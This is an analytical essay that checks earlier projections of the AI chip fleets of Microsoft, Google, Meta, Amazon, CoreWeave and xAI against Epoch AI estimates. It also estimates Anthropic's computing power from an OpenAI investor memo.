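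Later transfers are also hard to track. Epoch AI's totals are cumulative since 2022, so they may still count a chip toward its first owner after that owner has sold or retired it. This probably had little effect by the end of 2025, because most of the world's AI computing power was less than two years old, but it will matter more as Hopper chips age. The totals also omit chips designed by Microsoft and Meta, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own. Epoch AI thinks the chip types it tracks make up the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

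The largest unknown is still how the purchases divide among the five companies. Nvidia's statements limit the total, and capital expenditure somewhat limits the estimates for Microsoft and Meta, but many divisions fit both. For example, moving two percentage points from Amazon to Google would shift nearly $4 billion of a year's purchases and still fit these constraints. If Bloomberg and Omdia made the same mistake about 2024, Epoch AI has probably carried it into 2025, because it started from their shares and changed them by only a few points.

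## Projections for the end of 2025 and how they turned out

The LessWrong author also projected each company's fleet a year ahead, to the end of 2025. The projection for Meta was close, but the other three were too low by a sixth to a third. The table compares the projections with the fleets implied by Epoch AI's 2026 data, all in H100e.

| Company | Post's estimate, end of 2024 | Post's projection, end of 2025 | From Epoch AI's data, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Middle of projection |
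|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 750,000 to 900,000 | 2.5 to 3.1 million | About 3.4 million | | 18% too low |
| Google | 1 to 1.5 million | 3.5 to 4.2 million | 4.98 million | 4.25 to 5.85 million | 23% too low |
| Meta | 550,000 to 650,000 | 1.9 to 2.5 million | 2.31 million | 1.87 to 2.84 million | 5% too low |
| Amazon | 250,000 to 400,000 | 1.3 to 1.6 million | About 2.2 million | | About a third too low |

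Xin Zhiyuan's *Exposure of the total number of GPUs from the top five global* (2024), a Chinese news summary of the post, lists the same ranges. Its headline total of 12.4 million for five companies (xAI is the fifth) is the sum of the upper ends, and the lower ends add up to 9.75 million.

The Google and Meta totals are Epoch AI's own, while the Microsoft and Amazon totals are calculated from its inputs. Google's and Meta's purchases imply that each percentage point of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue corresponded to about 89,000 to 95,000 H100e. At that rate, the 21% share that Epoch AI gives for Microsoft comes to roughly 1.93 million H100e. Adding the 1.34 million that Microsoft already had and about 145,000 H100e of new AMD chips gives 3.4 million.

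Amazon's 9% share comes to about 800,000 H100e. Amazon probably started the year with about 430,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, as Google did, and Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s add another 920,000.

The hyperscalers' combined holdings provide a rough check on these two totals. If the five hyperscalers owned 71% of about 20 million H100e, subtracting Google's and Meta's shares leaves 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The same arithmetic gives Oracle about 1.05 million, which brings the estimate for the three companies to 6.6 million. The 0.3 million shortfall is small, and some of it is probably Amazon's older chips, which the calculation leaves out.

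### From chip orders to fleets

The projections began with rumored orders for Nvidia's GB200, which the author took from the 2024 State of AI report, an annual review of the field. Microsoft had reportedly ordered between 700,000 and 1.4 million, Google 400,000 and Amazon 360,000. The author used 1 million for Microsoft. The report had no figure for Meta, so the author assumed Meta would spend 80% as much as Microsoft.

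Some of these chips were due in 2024 and were therefore already in that year's estimates. To avoid counting them twice, the author cut the orders by 15%. The rest of the method amounts to this:

fleet at end of 2025 = fleet at end of 2024 + (Blackwells × 2.2) ÷ Nvidia's share of new computing power

The factor of 2.2 converts Blackwells to H100e. Nvidia's share is 1 for Microsoft and Meta, which relied mostly on its chips. The estimate assumes a share of one third for Google and three quarters for Amazon, to account for TPUs and Trainium.

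| Company | Blackwells after the cut | Nvidia chips added (H100e) | All chips added (H100e) | Recalculated fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 850,000 | 1.87 million | 1.87 million | 2.6 to 2.8 million |
| Google | 340,000 | 748,000 | 2.24 million | 3.2 to 3.7 million |
| Meta | 680,000 | 1.50 million | 1.50 million | 2.0 to 2.1 million |
| Amazon | 306,000 | 673,000 | 898,000 | 1.1 to 1.3 million |

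The Microsoft and Meta results fall inside the published ranges, but the Google and Amazon results are too low. Without the 15% cut, Google's would be 3.6 to 4.1 million and Amazon's 1.3 to 1.5 million, which fit much better. The author may have forgotten to apply the cut to those two companies or added some Hoppers, since the post projected that Nvidia would make 2 million of them in 2025.

The cut was larger than needed to correct for double counting. The market research firm TrendForce found that there were "only limited shipments" of Blackwells in the last quarter of 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics. Nvidia's sales suggest that Microsoft had received 55,000 to 70,000 by the end of January 2025, or about 6% of a million-chip order. But buyers also cancelled or postponed some orders, which the projection didn't account for, so the oversized cut probably helped.

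The unit of the orders is also ambiguous, because "GB200" can mean a module containing two B200 chips, which is how Xin Zhiyuan describes it. If the orders counted modules, they represented twice as many chips, and Google's projection would rise by more than 2 million H100e. But the reported price shows that the orders counted single chips. Google's 400,000 GB200s were worth about $15 billion, or $37,500 each, which is the going price of a single Blackwell.

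### How much one Blackwell is worth

Using Epoch AI's 2.53 H100e per Blackwell instead of 2.2 raises the estimated compute bought from Nvidia by 15%. The middle of the recalculated range rises from 2.70 to 2.98 million H100e for Microsoft, from 3.49 to 3.83 million for Google, from 2.10 to 2.32 million for Meta, and from 1.22 to 1.36 million for Amazon.

By coincidence, this almost exactly cancels the 15% cut, because 0.85 × 2.53 is 2.15. Skipping the cut and keeping the old conversion therefore gives nearly the same fleet estimates as making the cut and using the new conversion.

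Conversions circulating in 2024 varied much more widely. Xin Zhiyuan cites launch figures in which a two-chip GB200 had seven times the performance of an H100 and trained models four times as fast. Each chip is therefore worth 3.5 H100s by the first measure and 2 by the second, which puts Microsoft's fleet between 2.5 and 3.8 million H100 equivalents. The projection's 2.2 was for training and was a sensible choice. The difference between 2.2 and 2.53 comes mostly from different units and shouldn't count as a forecasting error.

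### Where the gaps come from

The next table splits each company's fleet into what it held at the start of 2025 and what it added. The first number in each cell is from the recalculated projection, which uses the middle of the post's range for the starting fleet, and the second is from Epoch AI's data. All numbers are in millions of H100e.

| Company | Held at end of 2024 | Nvidia chips added | Other chips added | Total |
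|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.83 → 1.34 | 1.87 → 1.93 | 0 → 0.15 | 2.70 → 3.42 |
| Google | 1.25 → 1.36 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 1.50 → 2.81 | 3.49 → 4.98 |
| Meta | 0.60 → 0.83 | 1.50 → 1.24 | 0 → 0.24 | 2.10 → 2.31 |
| Amazon | 0.33 → 0.43 | 0.67 → 0.80 | 0.22 → 0.92 | 1.22 → 2.15 |
| All four | 3.0 → 4.0 | 4.8 → 4.8 | 1.7 → 4.1 | 9.5 → 12.9 |

The projected total for Nvidia chips was very good, but it looks better than it was because the projection and the figure it is compared with use different conversions. At 2.53 per Blackwell, the projected 4.8 million becomes 5.5 million, which is 15% too high. Other companies' chips account for about 2.4 million of the overall shortfall of 3.3 million, and the rest came from starting fleets that were too small.

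### Google's newer TPUs

Google accounts for more than half of the missing non-Nvidia chips. The author assumed that Nvidia would "continue to be" a third of Google's new computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's Nvidia fleet grew by about 800,000 H100e in 2025 and its whole fleet by 3.62 million, so Nvidia supplied only 22%. Correcting that share and the Blackwell conversion gives these fleets:

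| Nvidia's share of new computing power | At 2.2 H100e per Blackwell | At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.2 to 3.7 million | 3.6 to 4.1 million |
| 22% | 4.4 to 4.9 million | 4.9 to 5.4 million |

Correcting the share alone adds 1.16 million H100e, while correcting the conversion alone adds 340,000. With both corrected, the middle of the range is 5.16 million. This is slightly above Epoch AI's 4.98 million because 340,000 Blackwells at 2.53 H100e each come to a little more than Google's estimated purchases from Nvidia.

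This recalculation shows where the error was, but it can't confirm the method, because the 22% comes from the same data used to score the result. The 22% is also uncertain. If the 2024 figures are right, setting the estimate for either Google's Nvidia fleet or its TPU fleet to the ends of its 90% interval gives shares from 15% to 29%, so a share of one third looks too high.

An error in the share also changes the projection more when the share is small. Lowering the share by one percentage point adds about 70,000 H100e to the projection if the share is a third, and about 160,000 if it is 22%.

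The author's estimate that Nvidia chips made up a third of Google's fleet was about right at the time. Epoch AI later put the share at 32% at the end of 2024. But the TPUs Google added in 2025 were much more powerful than earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in each of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 chips added 2.81 million H100e, or about 1.4 each. The 2024 chips can't have averaged more than about 0.46, even if Google's entire TPU fleet had arrived that year. Computing power per TPU at least tripled, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the number of TPUs could still have missed most of the growth.

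### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon's projection failed for a similar reason. It assumed that Nvidia would supply three quarters of Amazon's new computing power, which left only about 224,000 H100e for Trainium, roughly a quarter of the Trainium capacity Amazon deployed. Nvidia's actual share was probably a little under half. Replacing 75% with 47% raises the projection to between 1.7 and 1.8 million H100e, and then using 2.53 H100e per Blackwell raises it to between 1.9 and 2.0 million. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from using too low a figure for Amazon's starting fleet.

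The author had reasons to expect little from Trainium. Amazon was offering $110 million in free credits to get people to try its chips, and the only count available was the 40,000 set aside for that program. But Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had also said that the company had gone back to its manufacturers several times to ask for many more Trainium2s than planned. The author quoted this statement and reasonably concluded that few would arrive in 2024, but should probably have given it more weight in the projection for 2025.

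The projection for Microsoft was nearly right about purchases but started from too large an estimate of the company's existing fleet. The recalculated total is 700,000 H100e lower than projected, and about 500,000 of that gap already existed at the end of 2024, for the same reasons that affected the original estimate scaled from Meta.

The projection for Meta was accurate partly by luck. The 80% assumption matches the low end of the post's comparison for 2024, since 600,000 is 80% of 750,000. But that was a ratio of total holdings, and the author applied it to a year of purchases. By Epoch AI's shares, Meta bought only about 62% as much from Nvidia as Microsoft did in 2025 (13% against 21%). The projection therefore gave Meta too many Nvidia chips, but it also left out about 240,000 H100e of new AMD chips. These errors almost cancel, so the method has Meta adding 1.50 million H100e, close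 to the 1.48 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply.

### The size of the market and each company's share

A company's purchases from Nvidia equal Nvidia's total sales multiplied by the company's share, and the post was wrong about both. It projected that Nvidia would sell 2 million Hoppers and 5 million Blackwells in 2025, equal to 13 million H100e at 2.2 per Blackwell. Dividing Google's and Meta's estimated purchases by their shares, and allowing for bulk discounts, gives a total closer to 9 million H100e.

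Nvidia's own count also suggests that the forecast was too high. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwells by October 2025. At about 400,000 a month, its total would still have been under 4 million at the end of the year, including those sold in 2024.

Nvidia's data-center revenue for fiscal 2026, however, was $194 billion, above the $177 billion estimate cited in the post. The post's chip and revenue forecasts were hard to reconcile with each other. It assumed about $25,000 of revenue per H100e in 2024 and a Blackwell price 60% to 70% above a Hopper's. At those prices, 7 million chips would have brought in about $255 billion.

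Overestimating the market made each order look like a smaller share of Nvidia's sales than it was, but it didn't inflate the fleet estimates, which were based on orders. Microsoft's 1.87 million H100e would have been 14% of a 13-million market, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 21%. The share was too low by a factor of about 1.5 and the market too large by a factor of about 1.4, so the errors nearly cancel. Correcting only the share to 21% would have made the forecast worse by raising Microsoft's projected purchases from 1.9 million to 2.7 million H100e.

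The author checked Microsoft's share of Nvidia's total revenue, calculating that 850,000 Blackwells would account for about 12%, and took this as consistent with a slight decline from 13% in 2024. But the 13% was probably a year out of date, and analysts' estimates for 2024 were around 19%. Compared with 19%, 12% would have looked like a sharp drop, and the author might have questioned either the order or the market forecast.

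The projected overall growth rate was about right. The midpoints of successive published ranges give 3.4-fold growth in the four companies' combined fleet, while Epoch AI's data imply about 3.2-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The projected growth was slightly too high, and the starting point was about a quarter too low.

### Owned chips and running chips

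These scores compare the projections with Epoch AI's estimates of ownership, and a different measure can reverse them. Epoch AI estimates that only 3.42 million H100e of Google's fleet (2.62 to 4.55 million) and 1.72 million of Meta's (1.31 to 2.29 million) were running at the end of 2025. Against those figures, the middle of the Google projection is 13% too high and the middle of the Meta projection 28% too high.

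The method adds ordered chips to existing ones without allowing for installation time, so it projects ownership. As estimates of usable computing power, its projections would have been too high for Google and Meta.

The conversion to H100e is another weak point, because it counts only peak speed and the largest misses came from Google's and Amazon's own chips. Google's TPUs would have to be worth about 21% less than their peak speeds suggest for its fleet to fall to 4.2 million, the top of the projected range. A discount of that size is quite possible for some uses. Amazon's Trainium chips would have to be worth about 60% less for its fleet to fall to 1.6 million. The conclusion that the projection was too low is therefore more secure for Amazon than for Google, even though the estimate of Amazon's total is rougher.

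## CoreWeave and xAI, whose filings give counts and power

The 2025 projections for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon can only be checked against other estimates, because none of the four publishes a count of all its chips. Two smaller companies, CoreWeave and xAI, have disclosed both chip counts and power in megawatts. CoreWeave is a cloud company that mostly rents out Nvidia chips. xAI is Elon Musk's AI lab, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and now calls SpaceXAI. With their filings, we can take a ratio from one fleet, apply it to another and compare the result with the company's own figure.

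### Watts per chip

CoreWeave's March 2025 filing for its share sale gives its chips and power at the end of three successive years, according to Epoch AI:

| End of year | Chips | Power | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 |

The average rises because CoreWeave started with a mixture of older, low-power chips and then bought H100s. To get a figure for the newer chips alone, Epoch AI uses only what CoreWeave added in 2024:

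290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 chips = 1,472 watts per chip

Nearly all of these were H100s or H200s, which are rated at 700 watts each, about half the total power per GPU. The rest goes to other server components, networking and other computing equipment. Epoch AI separately calculated 1,454 watts per GPU from server specifications, about 1% less.

The calculation assumes that CoreWeave retired no chips in 2024 and that its megawatts are IT power. The first assumption has little effect on the result, which would be about 1,436 watts per chip if CoreWeave had retired 8,500 of its 2022 chips that year. The second matters more, but the figures support it. If the 290 megawatts covered whole buildings, with a fifth added to the IT power for cooling and other loads, each chip would have only about 1,230 watts of computing equipment, less than the 1,275 watts per chip that the servers alone need.

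xAI's figures allow a direct test. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, lists the chips and "compute power" of several clusters at xAI's two Memphis data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

| Cluster | Chips | Power | Watts per chip | Epoch AI's IT power for the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first | 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 1,300 | 1,472 |
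| Colossus 2, first | 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 1,909 | 2,080 |
| Colossus 2, second | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 2,000 | 2,258 |

(The GB300 is a later version of the GB200. The last column shows the values Epoch AI uses for CoreWeave.)

Dividing CoreWeave's 290 megawatts by xAI's 1,300 watts per chip gives 223,000 chips, 13% more than the 197,000 CoreWeave added. That is a good result for two companies with the same type of chip. The error probably comes from differing definitions of power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) treats SpaceX's figures as the power of the servers alone, without the extra 14% or so for other computing equipment.

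### CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025

CoreWeave stopped giving chip counts in 2025 but reported its power every quarter, which rose from 360 megawatts to 420, 470, 590 and 850. To estimate how many chips the extra 490 megawatts powers, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China shortly before each addition. It then divides each chip type's share of the power by that type's watts per chip, given in the table above.

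This gives about 247,000 new chips, for a total of 497,000. That total is worth 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. The totals imply that about three-quarters of the new chips were Blackwells. Treating every chip as an H100 would have given 577,000 H100e, about a quarter less.

The interval looks too narrow. Epoch AI's simulation varies Nvidia's sales, the deployment lag and the power of each Blackwell, but it always assumes CoreWeave has Nvidia's average mix of chips. By the totals above, Blackwells used roughly four-fifths of the new power. The fleet would be about 845,000 H100e if they used all of it and about 715,000 if they used half, and both figures are outside the interval. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, since CoreWeave was offering GB200 systems to customers by February 2025, when few companies had them running.

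CoreWeave is also one of the few companies to say how long installation takes. Early in 2025, it reported a gap of about three months between buying chips and earning money from them. By the end of the year, it said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the buildings. Epoch AI therefore uses a lag of one quarter at the start of the year and about five weeks at the end. The shorter lag makes financial sense because the chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 or more each, so storing a quarter's purchases would tie up billions of dollars.

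Including chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed raises the estimate to 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI describes the addition as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals add up only if that number is in H100e. About 92% of CoreWeave's fleet was therefore running, compared with Epoch AI's 74% for Meta. Applying Meta's percentage to CoreWeave would put its running fleet at about 630,000 H100e, which is hard to reconcile with the power CoreWeave reported.

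### Two checks on the CoreWeave estimate

Epoch AI first checks its model of CoreWeave's fleet against revenue. It assumes that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers use the chips 80% of the time. The modeled fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 (interval $4.65 to $5.23 billion), while CoreWeave actually earned $5.1 billion.

The agreement is weaker evidence about the 2025 additions than it seems. About $3.5 billion of the modeled revenue comes from chips that CoreWeave already had at the start of the year, whose number it had disclosed. More than half of the new power arrived in the last quarter, too late to add much revenue. The result also depends on the assumed rate of use. At 90% instead of 80%, modeled revenue would be about $5.5 billion.

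The second check is a case of proportional scaling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts of IT power in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by CoreWeave's 850 megawatts gives 734,000 H100e, only 6% below the main estimate. But other sources for the ratio give quite different answers:

| Source of the ratio | H100e per megawatt | CoreWeave's fleet (H100e) |
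|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's own additions in 2024 | 679 | 577,000 |
| Abilene, March 2026 | 864 | 734,000 |
| Epoch AI's model of CoreWeave | 919 | 781,000 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,175 | 1.0 million |

Abilene should be near the bottom of this table with Colossus 2. Its chips are Blackwells, while more than half of CoreWeave's were still Hoppers, so a megawatt at Abilene should support much more computing power. At 2,080 watts per chip, 590 megawatts could run about 720,000 H100e of Blackwells, not 510,000. Perhaps the site had power ready for chips that hadn't arrived, or Epoch AI's estimate of its power is too high. Either way, Abilene matched CoreWeave's mixed fleet only because it had unusually little computing power per megawatt for a site full of Blackwells.

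The accuracy of a chips-to-megawatts ratio therefore depends much more on when companies bought their chips than on which companies are compared. The ratio carried over well between two groups of H100s, with a 13% error, but it can be off by a quarter or more in either direction between fleets from different years.

### Musk's 300,000 Blackwells

xAI's target gives a harder test of using a company's plans as an anchor. Musk had said that xAI would have a cluster of 300,000 Blackwells operating in summer 2025. The November 2024 LessWrong post allowed for some exaggeration and projected 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of the year. The middle of that range is still 300,000, so the only real discount was a few extra months.

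At the end of 2025, xAI probably had about 140,000 Blackwells running. Epoch AI gets this figure by adding the 30,000 that company statements put at Colossus 1, alongside 200,000 Hoppers, to the 110,000 in the first cluster at Colossus 2. It dates that cluster to October 19, relying partly on satellite images. The gas turbines that would power the site were not fully connected in early September but appeared to be by that date.

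| Date | Hoppers running | Blackwells running | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 200,000 | 140,000 | 554,000 |
| April 2026 | 200,000 | 250,000 | 832,000 |
| June 2026 | 200,000 | 470,000 | 1.39 million |

xAI passed 300,000 Blackwells between April and June 2026, roughly nine months to a year after Musk's target date. At the end of summer 2025, it had at most the 30,000 at Colossus 1, a tenth of what Musk had promised.

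xAI built a cluster of the size Musk predicted, but later than he said it would. For an anchor, the date matters as much as the size. If a fleet grows 3.3-fold a year, as world capacity has, a target met nine months late overstates the fleet on the target date by a factor of about 2.4. Meta's 600,000 was a much safer anchor because Meta probably owned that many by its deadline, whether or not all of them were running.

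The post's projection is more accurate in H100e. Its range for xAI's whole fleet was 550,000 to 1 million, and the actual figure of 554,000 is just inside it. The post seems to have started from the 100,000 H100s that xAI had announced in 2024, which left out the second 100,000 Hoppers at Colossus 1. It also counted each Blackwell as 2.2 H100e instead of 2.53. Those two errors lowered the projection, while overestimating the number of Blackwells raised it.

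Scaling from capital expenditure would instead have underestimated xAI's growth. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 and added about 1.48 million H100e. SpaceX reports $12.7 billion of capital expenditure for its AI business that year, which would buy about 260,000 H100e at Meta's ratio, but Colossus grew by about 387,000. Meta's total covers everything the company builds, while xAI spent nearly all of its money on AI computing. Outside investors also own part of Colossus 2, so some of its cost may not appear in SpaceX's figure.

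### Chips delivered but not yet running

Musk's claim was about chips in operation, but the LessWrong post projected how many xAI would *have*, so it is less certain that the projection was too high. xAI needed another 60,000 Blackwells to reach the bottom of the projected range, and its next cluster had 110,000.

Satellite images suggest that this second cluster was not running in mid-January 2026 but was by early April. Epoch AI estimates a one-third chance that some of it was running at the end of December, and a little over a 5% chance that enough was running to bring the total to 200,000. But xAI may have had chips by then that weren't yet running. If it took a full quarter to install them, nearly all had arrived by the end of the year, and xAI owned up to 250,000 Blackwells. If it took five weeks, as CoreWeave did, most may have arrived in January or later. SpaceX says it brought the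 cluster online in 64 days, but doesn't specify in its prospectus when the 64 days began, so either installation time is possible.

The projection was wrong for running chips but may have been right for owned ones. The difference between owned and running chips also affects comparisons between companies. Unlike the hyperscalers' chips, xAI's usually enter the ownership data only when a data center starts up, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this tends to understate what xAI owns. If all of the second cluster had arrived by December, xAI's fleet was 832,000 H100e, about 50% larger than the published figure. Scaling Meta's owned fleet by a ratio based on xAI's running fleet would carry this mismatch into the estimate.

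### xAI's fleet in late 2026

The prospectus gives about 1.0 gigawatt of compute power for the two sites together. At the filing's rates of power per chip, the 450,000 chips running in April needed only about 750 megawatts. SpaceX has since given the same 1.0 gigawatt as its "nameplate" capacity on March 31, so the total probably doesn't include the next expansion and more likely includes equipment that the figures for single clusters omit. Dividing the total by the power per chip in a single cluster would therefore overestimate the number of chips.

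Nameplate capacity had risen to 1.4 gigawatts by June 30 and 1.7 by September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). If each gigawatt supported as much computing power in September as in June, the fleet had reached about 1.7 million H100e.

A chip count gives nearly the same result. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) puts the total after that addition at 1.44 million. Subtracting the 660,000 leaves 780,000 chips in late September, which is 110,000 more than in Epoch AI's June estimate, the usual size of one cluster. If those 110,000 chips are Blackwells, the fleet was 1.67 million H100e. Both estimates rely on the company's own statements, so they could share an error, but they use different quantities.

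In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, its June level. Satellite-based estimates are only as recent as the last image analyzed. They are also approximate. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though Colossus is among the better-documented sites.

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which at the June ratio is 2.5 to 3 million H100e. Adding all 660,000 extra chips would bring the fleet to about 3.3 million. Epoch AI's August projection was lower, at 1.82 million for Colossus 2 in early 2027, or 2.1 million including Colossus 1. Given what happened to the 2025 target, the lower figure is a more sensible starting point, though Epoch AI made that projection before SpaceX reported its growth over the summer.

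Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026, close to the 1.39 million implied by the September chip count. Construction already visible to outsiders is a better basis for a forecast than an executive's target, at least over a year or so.

Musk's newer targets are much larger and less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* describes a goal of 10 gigawatts of total capacity by the end of 2027, seven times the June capacity. Its later article, *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, describes a plan for SpaceX to add 10 gigawatts in 2027 alone, which analysts called realistic. If SpaceX ends 2026 with 2.5 to 3 gigawatts, the later plan would bring its total to 12.5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

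### Capacity rented to Anthropic and others

SpaceX owns these chips, but its AI lab uses a shrinking share of them. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). The AI developer Reflection has a contract for $150 million a month. A fourth customer, which SpaceX hasn't named, was due to start paying $1.11 billion a month on December 1, as The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) reports.

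Only the Google contract has a clear price per chip, about $11.50 an hour. That is nearly four times the $3 that Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave's Blackwells in 2025, so dividing Google's payment by the $3 rate would give 420,000 chips instead of 110,000. A rental price from one company and year can therefore be a far worse guide to another company's fleet than a ratio of chips to megawatts.

Google's contract is a better basis for estimating the others. If its chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 278,000 H100e. Scaling by monthly payments gives about 335,000 H100e for the unnamed customer and 45,000 for Reflection. Anthropic's payment would cover about 380,000, which is all of Colossus 1 plus roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2. The four contracts total just over 1 million H100e, around 60% of SpaceX's September fleet. The true total could be higher if Anthropic pays less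 for Colossus 1's older chips.

Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available in mid-2026, after subtracting only Colossus 1. With all four contracts running and no new chips since September, it would have closer to 630,000. That is about the same as the 635,000, including some rented capacity, that Epoch AI estimated it was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX was still adding chips quickly, so its lab probably has more than 630,000. Still, a table of compute by owner would show the fleet tripling over a period when the compute available to the lab grew far less.

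## Anthropic's computing power estimated from OpenAI's

Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, Amazon, Google and several others, so no single supplier's accounts show its total. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 instead starts from a figure that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, gave its investors.

### OpenAI's memo to investors

OpenAI sent the memo in April 2026 under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. It compared its own capacity with its estimates for Anthropic:

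| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic, as estimated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 | | 3 to 4 GW |
| 2027 | | 7 to 8 GW |

OpenAI was planning for 30 gigawatts of computing power by 2030. It told investors that Anthropic was on "a meaningfully smaller curve" and that the gap was widening.

Both companies were preparing to go public, Quartz reported, and OpenAI was defending its heavy spending. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that some competitors were "YOLO-ing". OpenAI replied in the memo that Anthropic's caution looked "more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* suggests another motive for the memo. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a powerful model that it offered only to selected partners, citing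 safety. Some observers wondered whether Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to offer Mythos more widely, and OpenAI pointed its investors to an analysis that raised the same possibility.

OpenAI therefore had reasons to overstate its own capacity and understate Anthropic's. Either bias would make the ratio of Anthropic's capacity to OpenAI's too low. But for 2025, the memo gives a higher ratio than the two companies' spending or revenue does, so OpenAI's motive can't explain why the three ratios differ. The memo's forecasts are more suspect, because nobody could check them at the time and OpenAI's case depended on them.

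Anthropic didn't dispute the figures. When Bloomberg and CNBC asked for comment, it referred them to remarks by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about a new agreement with Google and Broadcom, which Rao called "our most significant compute commitment to date". Anthropic (2026) had announced the agreement two days before the memo. The agreement covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027, so it doesn't affect the 1.4-gigawatt figure.

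### Scaling by power, spending and revenue

The estimate starts from OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts to chips much as it did for CoreWeave, using watts per chip and the mix of chips that Nvidia had recently been selling. This gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, or about 916 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI sees a 10% chance that OpenAI was quoting the power of whole buildings, which would lower the estimate to a little over 1 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, so the 1.74 million figure is fairly well supported.

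| Quantity | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio | Anthropic's computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 0.74 | 1.28 million |
| Cloud spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 0.42 | 0.73 million |
| Annualized revenue, around the end of 2025 | $9 billion | $25 billion | 0.36 | 0.63 million |

The revenue figures come from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace, which suits an estimate of computing power on a particular date. Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was only about half its annualized revenue at the end of the year. The dates don't quite match, because Anthropic's figure is from the end of 2025 and OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion by February 2026. If OpenAI's had been $20 billion in December, the ratio would be 0.45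 and the estimate 0.78 million.

The highest estimate is twice the lowest. All three use the same anchor, so the disagreement is entirely in the ratios.

### Why spending gives a lower estimate than power

The power ratio is about 1.77 times the spending ratio. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons, including growth late in the year, cheaper chips, and differences in power efficiency and accounting. Anthropic's later disclosures allow rough estimates of some of these effects.

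Spending is a flow over the whole year, while the gigawatts are a stock at the end of it. If a company's spending grows smoothly by a factor of *g* each year, its annual rate of spending at the end of the year is:

year-end rate = year's total × g × ln(g) ÷ (g − 1)

OpenAI's cloud spending grew from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.4, so its year-end rate was about $24.5 billion. Anthropic's grew from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, a factor of 2.7, so its year-end rate was about $10.8 billion. The ratio of Anthropic's rate to OpenAI's is 0.44, barely higher than before. Timing matters only if Anthropic's growth was more concentrated at the end of the year than the formula assumes.

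Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, became public in October 2026. According to Global Data Center Hub, it shows that compute and infrastructure expense was 160% of revenue in 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing and its first amendment, lists 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion. The expense was therefore about $7.3 billion, slightly more than the leaked figure of $6.8 billion.

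Sacra also gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $2.95 billion for the last quarter. That is 40% of the year's total, compared with 35% if spending had grown smoothly. The next quarter's expense was about $3.4 billion. Averaging the two quarters gives Anthropic a spending rate of about $12.7 billion a year at the turn of the year, or 0.52 of OpenAI's rate. This ratio assumes that OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, and it would be lower if OpenAI's spending was also concentrated late in the year.

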